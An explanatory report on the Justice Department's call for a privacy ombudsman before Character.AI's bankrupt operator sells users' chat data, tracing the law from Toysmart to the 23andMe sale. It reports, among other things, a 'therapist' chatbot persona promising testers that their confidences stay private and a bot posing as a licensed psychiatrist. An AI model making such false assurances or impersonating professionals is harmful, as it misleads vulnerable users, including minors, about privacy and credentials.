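# The Justice Department's privacy objection to the sale of Character.AI's chat data

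## Character.AI, its users' chats and its bankruptcy

Character.AI is a chatbot platform where people talk with invented characters. Its operator, Character Technologies, Inc., filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and offered its assets for sale, including its users' chats. The Justice Department monitors bankruptcies through regional officials called U.S. Trustees, and on 27 October the one responsible for Delaware told the court that it could not approve any sale of customer data without a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court on how a sale affects consumers' privacy. The court has since ordered that one be appointed, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) quotes in part. On 3 December Dent (2026) reported in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its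 brand* that the company had found a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. As of 6 December the judge has not ruled on the sale, and hearings are due on 7 and 8 December.

Reports differ on which office made the request. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026), which quotes the objection paragraph by paragraph, lists the U.S. Trustee for Regions 3 and 9 as the signatory and 27 October as the date. On 30 October, Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, attributed the filing to the Executive Office for U.S. Trustees. The regional official made the request, and Smalley named that official's head office. Both offices belong to the U.S. Trustee Program, which divides the country, except Alabama and North Carolina, into 21 regions. The Attorney General appoints a U.S. Trustee for each region,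 and the Executive Office in Washington sets policy for them and supervises their work. Region 3 includes Delaware, where this case is, and the same official also runs Region 9, which consists of Michigan and Ohio.

The Bankruptcy Code lets a U.S. Trustee comment on any issue in any bankruptcy case, though the judge makes the decisions. The office has no claim on the bankrupt company's money, so it can press points, such as customers' privacy, that creditors have little reason to raise because they mostly want a high price.

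### The platform and the data it holds

Users write most of the characters. They give each one a name and a temperament, and then they or strangers talk and role-play with it for as long as they like. The company calls this entertainment in its court papers, but many people also use the characters in other ways. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes young users for whom the characters acted as friends, therapists and romantic partners.

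The U.S. Trustee's inventory of the stored data, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, lists users' names, email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, locations and payment information, along with their interests, biographies, photos and chats. The U.S. Trustee added that the data may include health information, and that the users "include or previously included minors". In a later report, dated 2 December, Harrison Dupré also listed IP addresses and risk scores among the data for sale.

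According to the objection, about 12 million people worldwide use the platform each month, and active users average about 120 minutes a day on it. The many state attorneys general who have intervened in the case count accounts instead of active users, and put the total at more than 21 million in the United States alone. The account total can be higher because accounts stay on the company's servers after their owners stop using them. For a sale of stored data, the number of accounts is more relevant. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the digital advertising news site PPC Land, reported that the holders of 2.1 million US accounts had declared an age under 18. That figure is probably too low because it leaves out children who gave a false birth date, although one child may hold several accounts.

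Unlike a search engine or a shop, such a service lets people act out fears, desires and family quarrels through fictional role-play. A transcript doesn't reliably show where the fiction stops. A stranger who reads it could mistake an invented addiction for a real one, or the reverse, and either mistake could hurt the person who wrote it.

A "therapist" character openly invites users to confide in it. One told testers from two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, takes the exchange from a notice that the attorneys general filed with the court. The promise came from a chatbot persona and was not written by the company as policy, but it shows what a user may have believed while typing.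 Human therapists owe patients a legal duty of confidence, and the federal health-privacy rules known as HIPAA bind most doctors, hospitals and insurers but generally don't cover consumer chatbots. The Consumer Federation of America has since warned the judge that advertising-technology firms and data brokers could exploit the therapist chats, as Rijo reported in *What the therapist bot heard* (2026).

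Removing users' names from the chats would give them only limited protection. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that people give chatbots details specific enough to identify them without a name, and that AI makes it easier to infer sensitive traits from what they wrote. A few months of conversation might mention a school, a town, a diagnosis and a sister's wedding, a combination that would fit few people.

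### From a billion-dollar valuation to Chapter 11

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who had built conversational models at Google, founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened the platform to the public in 2022. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, when it raised $150 million in a round led by the venture firm a16z (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). In August 2024 Google rehired both founders, hired part of their research team, and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. Harrison Dupré values the deal at $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its app and users and continued operating.

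The first lawsuit came two months later, in October 2024, when the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide that February, sued the company. She alleged that its chatbots had sexually and emotionally abused her son and that this led to his death. Other families also sued, at least seven in all by Smalley's count, some over suicides and some over other harm to mental health. In January 2026 the company and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No court has therefore decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

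By then the company had barred minors from its main product, open-ended chat. It announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose access by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then, and that it would start checking ages. Younger users could still make things such as videos and stories with the characters. The ban stopped new conversations but left existing data on the company's servers. Almost a year later, the attorneys general still counted 2.1 million accounts with a declared age under 18.

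Governments acted later than the families, but more of them did so. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered the company and six others to explain how they protect children. Kentucky sued in January 2026, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a bot that had presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. Both states are now on the company's list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors. The chief executive, Colin Adams, said in a sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*.

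The lawsuits appear to explain only part of Character.AI's collapse. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on Koebler's reporting, sets out the figures Adams gave the court. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on its employees, or about $9.5 million a month in total. Its monthly revenue, including advertising, never exceeded $5.3 million, so it would have lost at least $4 million a month even without legal costs. It had tried to save itself by cutting staff, selling advertisements and adapting freely available models instead of developing its own, but as of August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

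The lawsuits seem to have hurt the company most by deterring potential buyers and investors. In August 2025 the company hired an investment bank to find a buyer or new financing. The bank approached about 28 parties and received one proposal, which the company judged unworkable. Those who declined liked the product and its users but said that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great", according to a declaration by the company's current banker, described in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026). The banker wants the court to approve a quick auction and so has a motive to describe the earlier search as thorough, but the account fits the public record of lawsuits and investigations.

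Two parties, including Disney, were still negotiating in September 2026. On 12 October the company filed under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, and the case, number 26-11603, went to Judge Brendan Shannon. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In Chapter 11 the bankrupt company, or debtor, usually keeps running its business under court supervision. Most lawsuits against it stop while the case lasts, though governments can still enforce laws that protect the public. Some debtors use the time to agree on a repayment plan and stay in business, but Character.AI planned a sale from the start. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it hoped for a bid that would keep the platform running and would otherwise wind the platform down. It also said that its privacy policy still applied to their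 data, and reminded them that they could delete their accounts or export what was in them.

### How a section 363 sale works

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a debtor sell assets outside its ordinary business if the court approves. The debtor first files a motion asking the judge to set bidding procedures, the rules on who may bid, by when and on what terms. Character.AI filed its motion on 13 October and proposed to finish by 24 November. After a contested hearing on 30 October, Judge Shannon approved a slower timetable on 4 November.

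Most debtors come to court with a first bidder already signed up. This bidder, called the stalking horse, makes an offer that sets the minimum price for the auction. It has paid for research that rivals can use, and it may still lose, so it usually asks for a fee if someone outbids it. Disney was the stalking horse for the assets it wanted. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports a fee of $700,000 and a minimum rival bid of $21.7 million, which is Disney's $20 million plus the fee and another $1 million. Such terms can discourage competition, and the U.S. Trustee often contests them. An article from the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI) describes three recent Delaware cases in which the Trustee's office questioned, among other things, whether the fee benefited the estate, which is the pool of assets from which creditors hope to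 be paid.

*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the court-approved notice that the company posted, gives the remaining dates. Objections to the sale were due on 18 November and bids on 24 November. The auction was set for 1 December and the sale hearing for 3 and 4 December, though the hearing has since been moved to 7 and 8 December. Anyone objecting to the sale itself therefore had to file at least six days before the bid deadline. After the auction, the notice allowed only narrower objections, for instance to how the auction was run or to a winning bidder that had not been a stalking horse.

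At the sale hearing, the judge asks whether the debtor has a sound business reason to sell, whether the people affected had proper notice, and whether the buyer acted in good faith and offers a fair price. If satisfied, the judge signs a sale order, which can include conditions. The money and the assets then change hands at closing. By default, a sale order takes effect only after 14 days, which gives opponents time to appeal, but the judge can shorten or waive this delay. Disney's contract sets a closing deadline of 17 December. If Judge Shannon signed the order on 8 December, the sale would miss that deadline unless the judge also shortened the delay.

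The company has asked to sell its assets "free and clear", which means the buyer takes them without the seller's debts or the claims against it. A creditor with a lien on the assets gets a lien on the sale proceeds instead, and a family with a claim over past harm must seek payment from the estate and generally cannot pursue the buyer. This is the main reason Character.AI is in bankruptcy. The 28 parties had stayed away because of the lawsuits, and a free-and-clear order removes much of what they feared.

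The buyer must still obey the law when it uses the assets after the sale, and personal data is subject to additional rules. Spencer Fane, a law firm that has written about the bankruptcies of AI companies, calls such data sales legally treacherous and says they can conflict with California's privacy statutes when the buyer plans to feed the data into a language model. Federal bankruptcy law also restricts these sales, and the request for an ombudsman is based on that restriction.

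The company is short of cash and wants the process finished quickly. Disney still owes $12.5 million of its purchase price, which would cover about six weeks of losses at the August rate. That rate probably overstates current losses, since Disney has by now taken on most of the staff. Even so, every week of delay reduces what creditors will receive, and the company told the court in October that it could not support a much longer process. The platform also loses value during a delay, because users who expect a shutdown leave. An independent review of the data takes time, so it sets the interests of creditors against those of users.

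### Disney's offer and what it leaves for others

Disney, which a year earlier sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over chatbots that used its characters without permission, now offers $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. It paid $7.5 million of that before the bankruptcy began. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes the licence as perpetual, meaning that it never expires, and non-exclusive, meaning that the company, or whoever buys the rest of it, can keep using the same technology and license it to others.

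Several states complained that this arrangement favored Disney in the auction. Rijo reported in *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (2026) that Disney would keep the former chief executive and the staff it had hired, and collect its fee, even if a rival outbid it. The judge let the fee and the price floor stand. The complaint still had some merit, because a winning rival would have had to run the technology without most of the people who knew how it worked.

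The licence excludes user data and conversations, as well as the app and the brand, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. The company told the court that Disney was buying no personally identifiable information, and the U.S. Trustee agreed that the Disney deal did not appear to include any.

The problem was with the assets Disney did not want: the app, the website, the brand, the AI models, the accounts and the chats. Character.AI's motion covered "all or substantially all" of its assets, and the bidding procedures allowed it to name further stalking horses for whatever Disney left. A buyer who hoped to keep the service running would want the accounts, because users are most of what the platform has left, and the chats, because they are a large part of what brings those users back. When the U.S. Trustee filed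 the objection on 27 October, nobody had publicly offered to buy any of these remaining assets. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs, offered $10 million in mid-November.

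## How US law came to limit the sale of customer data in bankruptcy, 2000 to 2024

The bankruptcy rule behind the U.S. Trustee's objection grew out of the failure of Toysmart.com, an online seller of educational toys based in Waltham, Massachusetts. A Disney subsidiary, Buena Vista Internet Group, owned 60% of the company. From September 1999, Toysmart told customers on its website that "your information will never be shared with a third party". When it failed in 2000, it had data on about 250,000 customers, including names, addresses, billing details, shopping preferences, and family profiles with children's names and birth dates.

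### Toysmart, 2000 and 2001

Toysmart announced on 22 May 2000 that it was closing and selling its assets, which included its customer list. TRUSTe, a non-profit that had licensed the site to display its privacy seal, alerted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Creditors filed a bankruptcy petition against Toysmart on 9 June, and on 10 July the FTC sued to stop the sale. Because the United States had no general privacy statute, the FTC relied on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids companies from deceiving customers. It accused Toysmart of doing so by breaking a promise about their data.

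The two sides settled eleven days later. Toysmart could sell the list only together with the whole website, and only to a "Qualified Buyer", meaning a company in a related market that agreed to take over Toysmart's obligations to its customers. The buyer would have to follow the old privacy policy and get customers' active consent before putting their existing data to a new use. If the bankruptcy court approved no such sale or reorganization plan within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the data. The FTC also charged Toysmart with collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and the settlement required Toysmart to delete that data at once. This was the agency's first case under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

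The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. Orson Swindle, who voted against it, wanted no sale at all, because "'never' really means never". Sheila Anthony, the other dissenter, thought a buyer's similarity to Toysmart was a poor substitute for asking the customers. Mozelle Thompson voted in favor but shared some of their doubts and urged any buyer to let customers opt out.

More than 40 state attorneys general opposed the sale too. They thought any sale would break the pledge, because even a careful toy seller was a third party. On 17 August Judge Carol Kenner declined to approve the FTC's terms. She saw no need to set conditions before anyone had bid, as Multichannel Merchant's *Toysmart.com* and Chief Marketer's *Judge Rules Toysmart Can't Sell Customer Lists Yet* reported.

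The case ended in January 2001 without a sale. Buena Vista agreed to pay Toysmart's creditors $50,000 to have the list destroyed, although an unnamed company had offered more than $100,000 for it. According to InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*, the creditors accepted the lower sum because the FTC and the states had threatened to keep suing. They gave up little, since they claimed about $25 million and even the higher offer would have paid them roughly 0.4 cents on the dollar. Judge Kenner approved the plan but didn't let Buena Vista have the list either. She ordered Toysmart's lawyers to hold it and destroy it once the creditors' claims had been satisfied (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, *FTC vs. Toysmart*, 2001).

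The bankruptcy court in that case never adopted the FTC's terms, and nobody bought data under them, but they became the model for later sales. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) calls them the template for selling personal data in violation of a privacy policy.

The settlement also left the underlying law unclear. Warren Agin, a Boston lawyer who followed the case and later served as an ombudsman, told InternetNews that a privacy pledge lacked some elements of a contract. He also questioned how literally to take Toysmart's promise, since the company had routinely given customers' addresses to United Parcel Service for deliveries.

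### The rule Congress wrote in 2005

Living.com, another failed internet company, settled a similar case with the Texas attorney general, according to an American Bankruptcy Institute article. The article traces the later legislation to the Toysmart and Living.com disputes. In 2001, Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch proposed an amendment to a bankruptcy bill. The amendment became law, with some changes, as part of the Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act of 2005.

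Bradley (2023), in *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* (Hastings Law Journal), makes a good argument for treating bankrupt companies differently from healthy ones. American privacy law depends partly on companies' fear of losing customers or paying damages, but a company that is about to close has few customers left to lose and may never pay a judgment against it. It may also have laid off the people who kept its data secure. Some ombudsmen have used that last point to argue for sales, saying that customers' data is safer with a solvent buyer. Bradley replies that destroying the data would be safer still, which ombudsmen seldom propose.

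Leahy made large claims for the amendment. Once a company had told parents that it would keep their children's information confidential, he said in the Senate, "it will be". The text that Congress passed promises less. The rule is one long sentence in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 363*, at paragraph (b)(1), and a judge can apply it as a series of questions:

1. When the company offered its product or service, did it disclose a policy that prohibits the transfer of personally identifiable information (PII) to parties not affiliated with it? If not, the rule doesn't apply.
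2. Was that policy in effect on the day the bankruptcy case began? If not, the rule doesn't apply.
3. Is the proposed sale consistent with the policy? If so, the sale needs no ombudsman.
4. If the sale would break the policy, has the U.S. Trustee appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, and has the court held a hearing after proper notice? The court cannot approve the sale until both have happened.
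5. Has anyone shown that the sale would violate some other law? If so, the court cannot approve it. If not, the court may approve it after considering the "facts, circumstances, and conditions" of the sale.

Toysmart would have had to go through all five. It had posted its promise on the site where it sold toys, and the promise was still there when the bankruptcy began on 9 June 2000. A sale to the highest bidder would have broken that promise, so the court would have needed an ombudsman and a hearing. The result would have depended on the other laws. The FTC had already sued on the ground that an unrestricted sale would be a deceptive practice, and with the states' support it might well have persuaded the judge. The ruling on a sale to a Qualified Buyer is harder to predict, because the FTC would have accepted such a sale and the states would not. The judge would have had to decide whether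 a company deceives its customers when it breaks a promise but makes the buyer keep the rest of its policy. So the rule would not have guaranteed that the children's information stayed confidential, even in the case that inspired it.

The rule might not have stopped a sale to Disney. It concerns policies against transfers to unaffiliated parties, and the Bankruptcy Code counts an owner of 20% or more of a company's voting shares as its affiliate. Disney's Buena Vista could therefore have argued that it was not a third party and that Toysmart could sell it the list without breaking any promise.

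The wording of the last question also favors sellers. The court need only find that "no showing was made" that the sale is unlawful, so the burden seems to fall on whoever objects. In the 2017 bankruptcy of the lingerie retailer Agent Provocateur, the ombudsman appeared to go further and read the clause to mean that the court need not consider other laws unless a party raises them.

The rule covers only sales under section 363(b), which excludes data that a company sells in the ordinary course of its business. A company can also sell its assets through a reorganization plan, on which creditors vote, and this does not require an ombudsman. Bradley gives this as at least one reason why the casino company Caesars had no ombudsman when it sold information on millions of customers in its bankruptcy, and he found no case with an ombudsman appointed to review a sale under a plan. A plan must still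 comply with the law, and creditors get more time and information than in a quick auction, but nobody is likely to represent the customers' interests.

### What counts as personally identifiable information

The definition, in paragraph 41A of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 101*, has two parts. The first covers a person's name, home address, email address, home telephone number, Social Security number and credit card number. These count only if the person gave them to the company in connection with obtaining a product or service for personal, family or household use.

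The second part covers information that the company holds "in connection with" something on that list. It includes birth dates, birthplaces and anything else about an identified person that, if disclosed, "will result in contacting or identifying" that person. Suppose a shop's records show that Jane Smith of 12 Oak Street was born on 4 May 1980 and bought a telescope. Her name and address are on the list, and her birth date counts because the shop stores it with them. The telescope purchase is harder to classify. Nobody could find her from the purchase alone, so it doesn't count on a narrow reading, but it does on a broader one because the whole record shows who bought the telescope. Chats stored under a user's name or email address pose the same problem.

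Bradley objects that the definition leaves out a lot of data that most people would call personal, such as usernames, IP addresses, locations and browsing histories. A company that stores these apart from names and email addresses may be able to sell them freely. Yet in 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that a zip code, a gender and a date of birth were probably enough, without a name, to single out 87% of Americans.

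The definition also excludes information that a company bought from a data broker, because the customer didn't provide it. It may exclude an address that someone typed in to receive advertising, since that person wasn't obtaining a product. In at least two cases, X-10 Wireless in 2013 and Earth Class Mail in 2015, the ombudsmen noted that marketing data of this kind lay outside the definition.

### The ombudsman's job

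When a sale needs an ombudsman, the judge orders the U.S. Trustee to appoint one. Section 332 of the Bankruptcy Code requires the ombudsman to be a "disinterested person" other than the U.S. Trustee. The term excludes the company's creditors, shareholders and insiders, anyone who has worked for it in the past two years, and anyone else whose interests materially conflict with those of the estate or its creditors.

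The ombudsman must be appointed at least seven days before the hearing on the sale, and many bankruptcy sales move so quickly that he or she gets little more time than that. In that time the ombudsman has to find out what data the company holds, compare the sale with the company's privacy policies (often several versions), and write a report. Bradley found that ombudsmen typically file their recommendations within a few days of appointment.

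The ombudsman's report may cover the company's privacy policy, the privacy consumers would lose or gain through the sale, the costs and benefits to them, and alternatives that would reduce the harm. The ombudsman may also speak at the hearing. Section 332 does not require an estimate of how much a proposed condition would reduce the price, so the company or the buyer has to raise it.

The judge can adopt the ombudsman's recommendations, change them or approve the sale without them. The ombudsman has no power to check afterwards whether the buyer has kept to the conditions. If the buyer breaks them, a regulator such as the FTC has to act. The ombudsman's fees come out of the bankruptcy estate.

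### What ombudsmen do in practice

Bradley, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, tried to examine every case from 2005 to mid-2020 in which a company offered consumer data for sale and an ombudsman filed a written report. His team found 141 such cases in federal bankruptcy dockets and obtained the complete set of appointment notices, reports and fee records for all but five.

Only 33 people had served as ombudsmen, and seven of them handled two-thirds of the cases. Six of the seven were privacy specialists and the other was a bankruptcy expert. About a third of the 33 were mainly bankruptcy lawyers. The median ombudsman charged $13,876 and, by Bradley's estimate, spent about 30 hours on the case. A few cost far more, and the most expensive, the ombudsman for the bookseller Borders, cost just over $305,000.

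Many of the reports consisted largely of quotations from the company's privacy policy and summaries of the law copied from earlier reports, and most recommended the conditions from Toysmart. Bradley calls the system "privacy theater", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Paul Schwartz, because he thinks it reassures the public but does little to protect it.

That judgment is harsher than some of the evidence supports. Standard conditions can still do good if they are the right ones, and Bradley agrees that ombudsmen sometimes help consumers. His example is RadioShack, the electronics chain, which in 2015 put the personal information of more than 117 million people up for sale. The FTC wrote to the ombudsman, Elise Frejka, explaining why the buyer's identity mattered. A company that takes over the whole business has a reason to treat customers' data well, because it wants to keep those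 customers, but a company that buys only the data may not. Frejka and the regulators then worked out conditions that kept much of the most sensitive information from being exploited. Her work cost the estate $119,861. Bradley doubts that the case is typical, because regulators and the press rarely take so much interest.

*Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, offers an explanation for the weak results. Bankruptcy is meant to preserve a company's value and free it from its debts, both quickly, but an ombudsman costs money, takes time and may restrict what a buyer can do with the data. Neither the company nor its creditors want one, so the ombudsman, often a sole practitioner, faces large law firms on the other side. The note adds that ombudsmen who want further appointments have a reason to keep their fees low and their reports short.

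The Borders case shows how much a condition can matter to a buyer. The ombudsman recommended that Barnes & Noble, a rival bookseller that wanted the customer data, should receive purchase histories only for customers who gave written consent. Barnes & Noble replied that this "would destroy the value of the transaction", because hardly anyone would answer a request from a company that had gone out of business. It had an interest in saying so, but the point is plausible. Most people ignore such messages, so a buyer loses most of the data if customers must opt in and very little if they can opt out.

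The note's main example of a better report comes from the case of Celsius Network, a cryptocurrency lender that filed for bankruptcy in 2022 with financial data on about 600,000 customers. The data included their wallet addresses, holdings and past transactions. Some of it had already leaked, and someone had built a searchable database from the leak. The U.S. Trustee asked for an ombudsman, but Celsius objected that the sale would comply with its privacy policy. The judge ordered the appointment anyway, reasoning that the court had discretion and that "a neutral third party would be helpful" with so much data at stake.

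In an 86-page report, the ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, recommended the usual Toysmart conditions. She also proposed that the sale exclude certain inactive accounts and that the buyer adopt standard security controls. Celsius agreed to warn its customers about phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money. Thomson charged about $127,000 for some 230 hours of work through June 2023, roughly nine times the median fee in Bradley's sample. The extra money paid for advice about the particular risks to these customers, which a copied report would have missed.

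The note is somewhat inconsistent about how much power ombudsmen have. It criticizes their inability to make anyone follow their advice, but also says that judges defer to them in practice. Both may be true if most ombudsmen recommend only what buyers will accept, since a judge can easily defer to a recommendation that nobody opposes. The dispute in Borders suggests that stricter advice meets more resistance.

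The remedies differ accordingly. The note proposes stronger ombudsmen, who could ask to join a case on their own initiative and could check on buyers after the sale. Judges would follow their recommendations unless someone gave a good reason not to. Bradley is less committed to keeping the ombudsman. He suggests that a lawyer from the U.S. Trustee's office or the FTC could do the same work, or that the seller could be required to prove to the judge that the sale is lawful. He also wants courts to publish the reports in one place, so nobody has to pay for the same legal research again.

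### Policies that permit a sale

The main criticism of the 2005 rule is that companies can avoid it through the wording of their privacy policies. The rule applies only to a policy that prohibits transfers, so a company that reserves the right to transfer its customers' data can usually sell that data without an ombudsman. Companies learned this from Toysmart before Congress acted. Amazon revised its privacy policy within two weeks of Judge Kenner's refusal to approve the FTC's terms. Business-transfer clauses, which reserve this right, are now common. In 2015, the New York Times examined the English-language policies or terms of 99 websites and found that in 85 of them, the company said it might transfer users' information in a merger, bankruptcy, asset sale or similar deal.

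Bankruptcy lawyers routinely use these clauses. When the bakery chain Le Pain Quotidien sought to sell its assets in 2020, it quoted the line in its policy about sharing information with a company that acquired the business, and concluded that it needed no ombudsman. The sale order in the retailer Sports Authority's 2016 bankruptcy stated that appointing an ombudsman was "not required", and Bradley found similar wording in the dockets of 80 other bankruptcies. This doesn't prove that 80 companies sold personal data without review. Lawyers copy such language from one case to the next, and Bradley found one version in a dispute over oil and gas properties, so some of the companies may have had no personal data to sell. His main sample can't show how often data is sold without an ombudsman either, because he chose cases that had one. But when companies in his searches argued that their policy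 allowed the sale, they always succeeded.

A company can also change its policy just before it files. Read strictly, the rule concerns only the policy in effect on the filing date, even if customers handed over their data under a more protective one. Some ombudsmen reject that reading. In General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy, the ombudsman relied on the company's older policies because GM had added the permission to transfer data only a month earlier. Bradley thinks theirs is a minority view.

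Another tactic is to hire a privacy expert before the bankruptcy begins. Frejka, the RadioShack ombudsman, wrote sworn statements for at least three companies, including the owner of the department store Lord & Taylor, and concluded each time that the sale needed no ombudsman. An expert hired early has more time than one appointed by the court. For the home-goods chain Pier 1, Frejka visited stores, or sent others, to confirm that the stores did not collect personal data. But the company chooses and pays the expert, and hopes the opinion will help the sale, so the court does not get the neutral advice that Congress intended.

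A permissive privacy policy doesn't prevent the appointment of an ombudsman. Judges have discretion to order one, as the Celsius case shows, and the U.S. Trustee can ask for one in any case. Bradley found a significant number of cases in which an ombudsman served even though the sale arguably broke no policy, but he describes them as a small minority of the cases in which companies transferred personal data. Judges have also turned down requests for an ombudsman, as an Arizona bankruptcy court did in 2018 because Medone Healthcare's policy contained a business-transfer clause.

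An objection can help customers even when no ombudsman is appointed. In 2017 the U.S. Trustee objected that Ignite Restaurant Group, a Texas company, had proposed to sell personal data without any analysis of privacy. Ignite responded with terms requiring the buyer to secure the data, respect customers' earlier requests not to receive marketing, and obtain their express consent before using the data in new ways. These terms resemble what ombudsmen usually recommend, and the estate apparently got them without paying for a report. However, no independent person checked whether they suited the data.

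A business-transfer clause also doesn't exempt a company from other laws. In February 2024 the FTC warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start sharing customers' data, or using it to train AI, after quietly changing its privacy policy to allow this. The warning applies in bankruptcy too. But if the policy permits the sale and nobody asks for an ombudsman, the court may approve the transfer without hearing from anyone whose job is to point out that it might break other laws.

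## The 23andMe sale and other sales of personal data, 2025 and 2026

The closest precedent for the Character.AI dispute is the bankruptcy of 23andMe, which sold consumers DNA tests that reported on their ancestry and their risk of certain illnesses. The company held genetic data on about 15 million people when it filed for Chapter 11 in St. Louis on 23 March 2025. The next day it asked the court for permission to auction nearly all its assets.

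Like Character.AI, 23andMe had looked for a buyer before filing for bankruptcy and found no workable offer. In 2023 hackers had obtained personal data on about 7 million of its customers. In the *Memorandum Opinion* explaining his decision on the sale, Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri wrote that the resulting legal claims were perhaps the biggest strain on the company's finances.

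### The company's alternative to an ombudsman

23andMe asked Walsh to rule at the outset that it needed no ombudsman, and he declined. The law firm White and Williams pointed out that the company's position had a legal basis, because the 2005 rule applies only to a policy that prohibits transfers. Every version of 23andMe's Privacy Statement since 2007 had warned customers that a merger or a sale of assets might include their data, and in 2022 the company added the word "bankruptcy" to that warning. But earlier versions had also promised not to sell individual data without explicit consent. Until December 2022, a separate notice for Californians said in bold type that the company did not sell personal information.

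On 7 April 23andMe offered to hire a "customer data representative" to review its privacy policies and security, advise on bidders, and report on whether a sale complied with those policies and with privacy law. An ombudsman would do much the same work, but the Bankruptcy Code does not provide for a customer data representative, and 23andMe would have chosen the representative itself. According to Foley Hoag's *23andMe Bankruptcy Update* (2025), the representative was also to balance consumers' interests against maximizing value for creditors.

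Texas and the U.S. Trustee each asked for an ombudsman that same week. Texas argued that each customer's data was covered by the policies in force when the customer handed it over. There had been at least 22 versions, and it was unclear which applied to whom. The U.S. Trustee added that it was not yet known whether the data would be sold with the business or separately, so nobody could say whether the policy allowed the sale. If the judge thought an ombudsman unnecessary, the U.S. Trustee wanted an examiner, a court-appointed investigator, to look into the same issues.

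The company would have chosen its own reviewer and, it hoped, closed the sale sooner. It also needed to calm its customers, who were deleting their accounts and so shrinking the main asset it had to sell. The U.S. Trustee would have gained a reviewer independent of the company. Texas stood to gain a neutral expert's report on its privacy statutes, which could help it show that the sale would break the law, as a state opposing a sale must do.

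23andMe gave way just before the hearing on 29 April and agreed to a privacy ombudsman. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Agrees to Back a Privacy Advocate for Customer DNA Data* (2025) called this a victory for federal and state officials. The agreement set seven questions for the ombudsman. Several came from the Bankruptcy Code's list, such as the costs and benefits to consumers. Others went beyond that list, including whether the sale would violate other laws and how good the security was at 23andMe and any buyer. The U.S. Trustee then appointed Neil Richards, a privacy scholar at Washington University in St. Louis.

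### What the ombudsman recommended

Richards filed a report of more than 200 pages on 11 June, about six weeks after the agreement. He read the company's "policy" broadly, to include its website's assurances that customers controlled their genetic data. He thought it "highly unlikely" that a typical customer had understood that a bankruptcy sale was possible. He could not say with certainty that the sale was consistent with the company's promises.

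He could not rule out that it would break the law either. The greatest risk came from state statutes on genetic privacy, many of which require a customer's express consent before certain transfers. He was less worried about the states' general privacy laws and consumer health laws, because these make exceptions for bankruptcy.

He mainly recommended that 23andMe get separate, express consent from each customer before transferring their data, even if no law required it. Failing that, the buyer could take the data but not use it until the customer agreed. His last choice, which he considered much weaker, was to notify customers of the sale and remind them that they could delete their data.

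Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), a commentary by a law firm that advises companies on such deals, says Richards's report reads like "a conclusion searching for supporting facts". It faults him for not asking whether a buyer that took over the whole business and kept all its promises would act consistently with the privacy policy. The criticism is fair, because the FTC had accepted a similar arrangement in Toysmart. But it is a weaker answer to the point about the genetic-privacy statutes, which can require consent even if the buyer keeps those promises.

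### The buyer and the states' demand for consent

The auction in May drew seven bidders. Regeneron, a drug company, won with $256 million. The runner-up was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, had set up to buy the company. TTAM then raised its offer to $305 million. When 23andMe reopened the bidding on 13 June, Regeneron did not respond.

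More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, mostly over privacy. Global News reported that 27 of the states and the District had also sued to block any sale without customers' consent. Most settled or stopped opposing the sale, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to oppose it. Their statutes generally require a DNA-testing company to get a customer's "separate express consent" before transferring or disclosing genetic data. Both sides apparently accepted that, where these laws applied, ticking a box at sign-up did not meet this requirement.

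23andMe replied first that federal bankruptcy law overrode the state statutes. The 2005 rule mentions other laws only for sales that break a company's policy, so 23andMe argued that a company whose policy permits the sale does not have to follow those laws.

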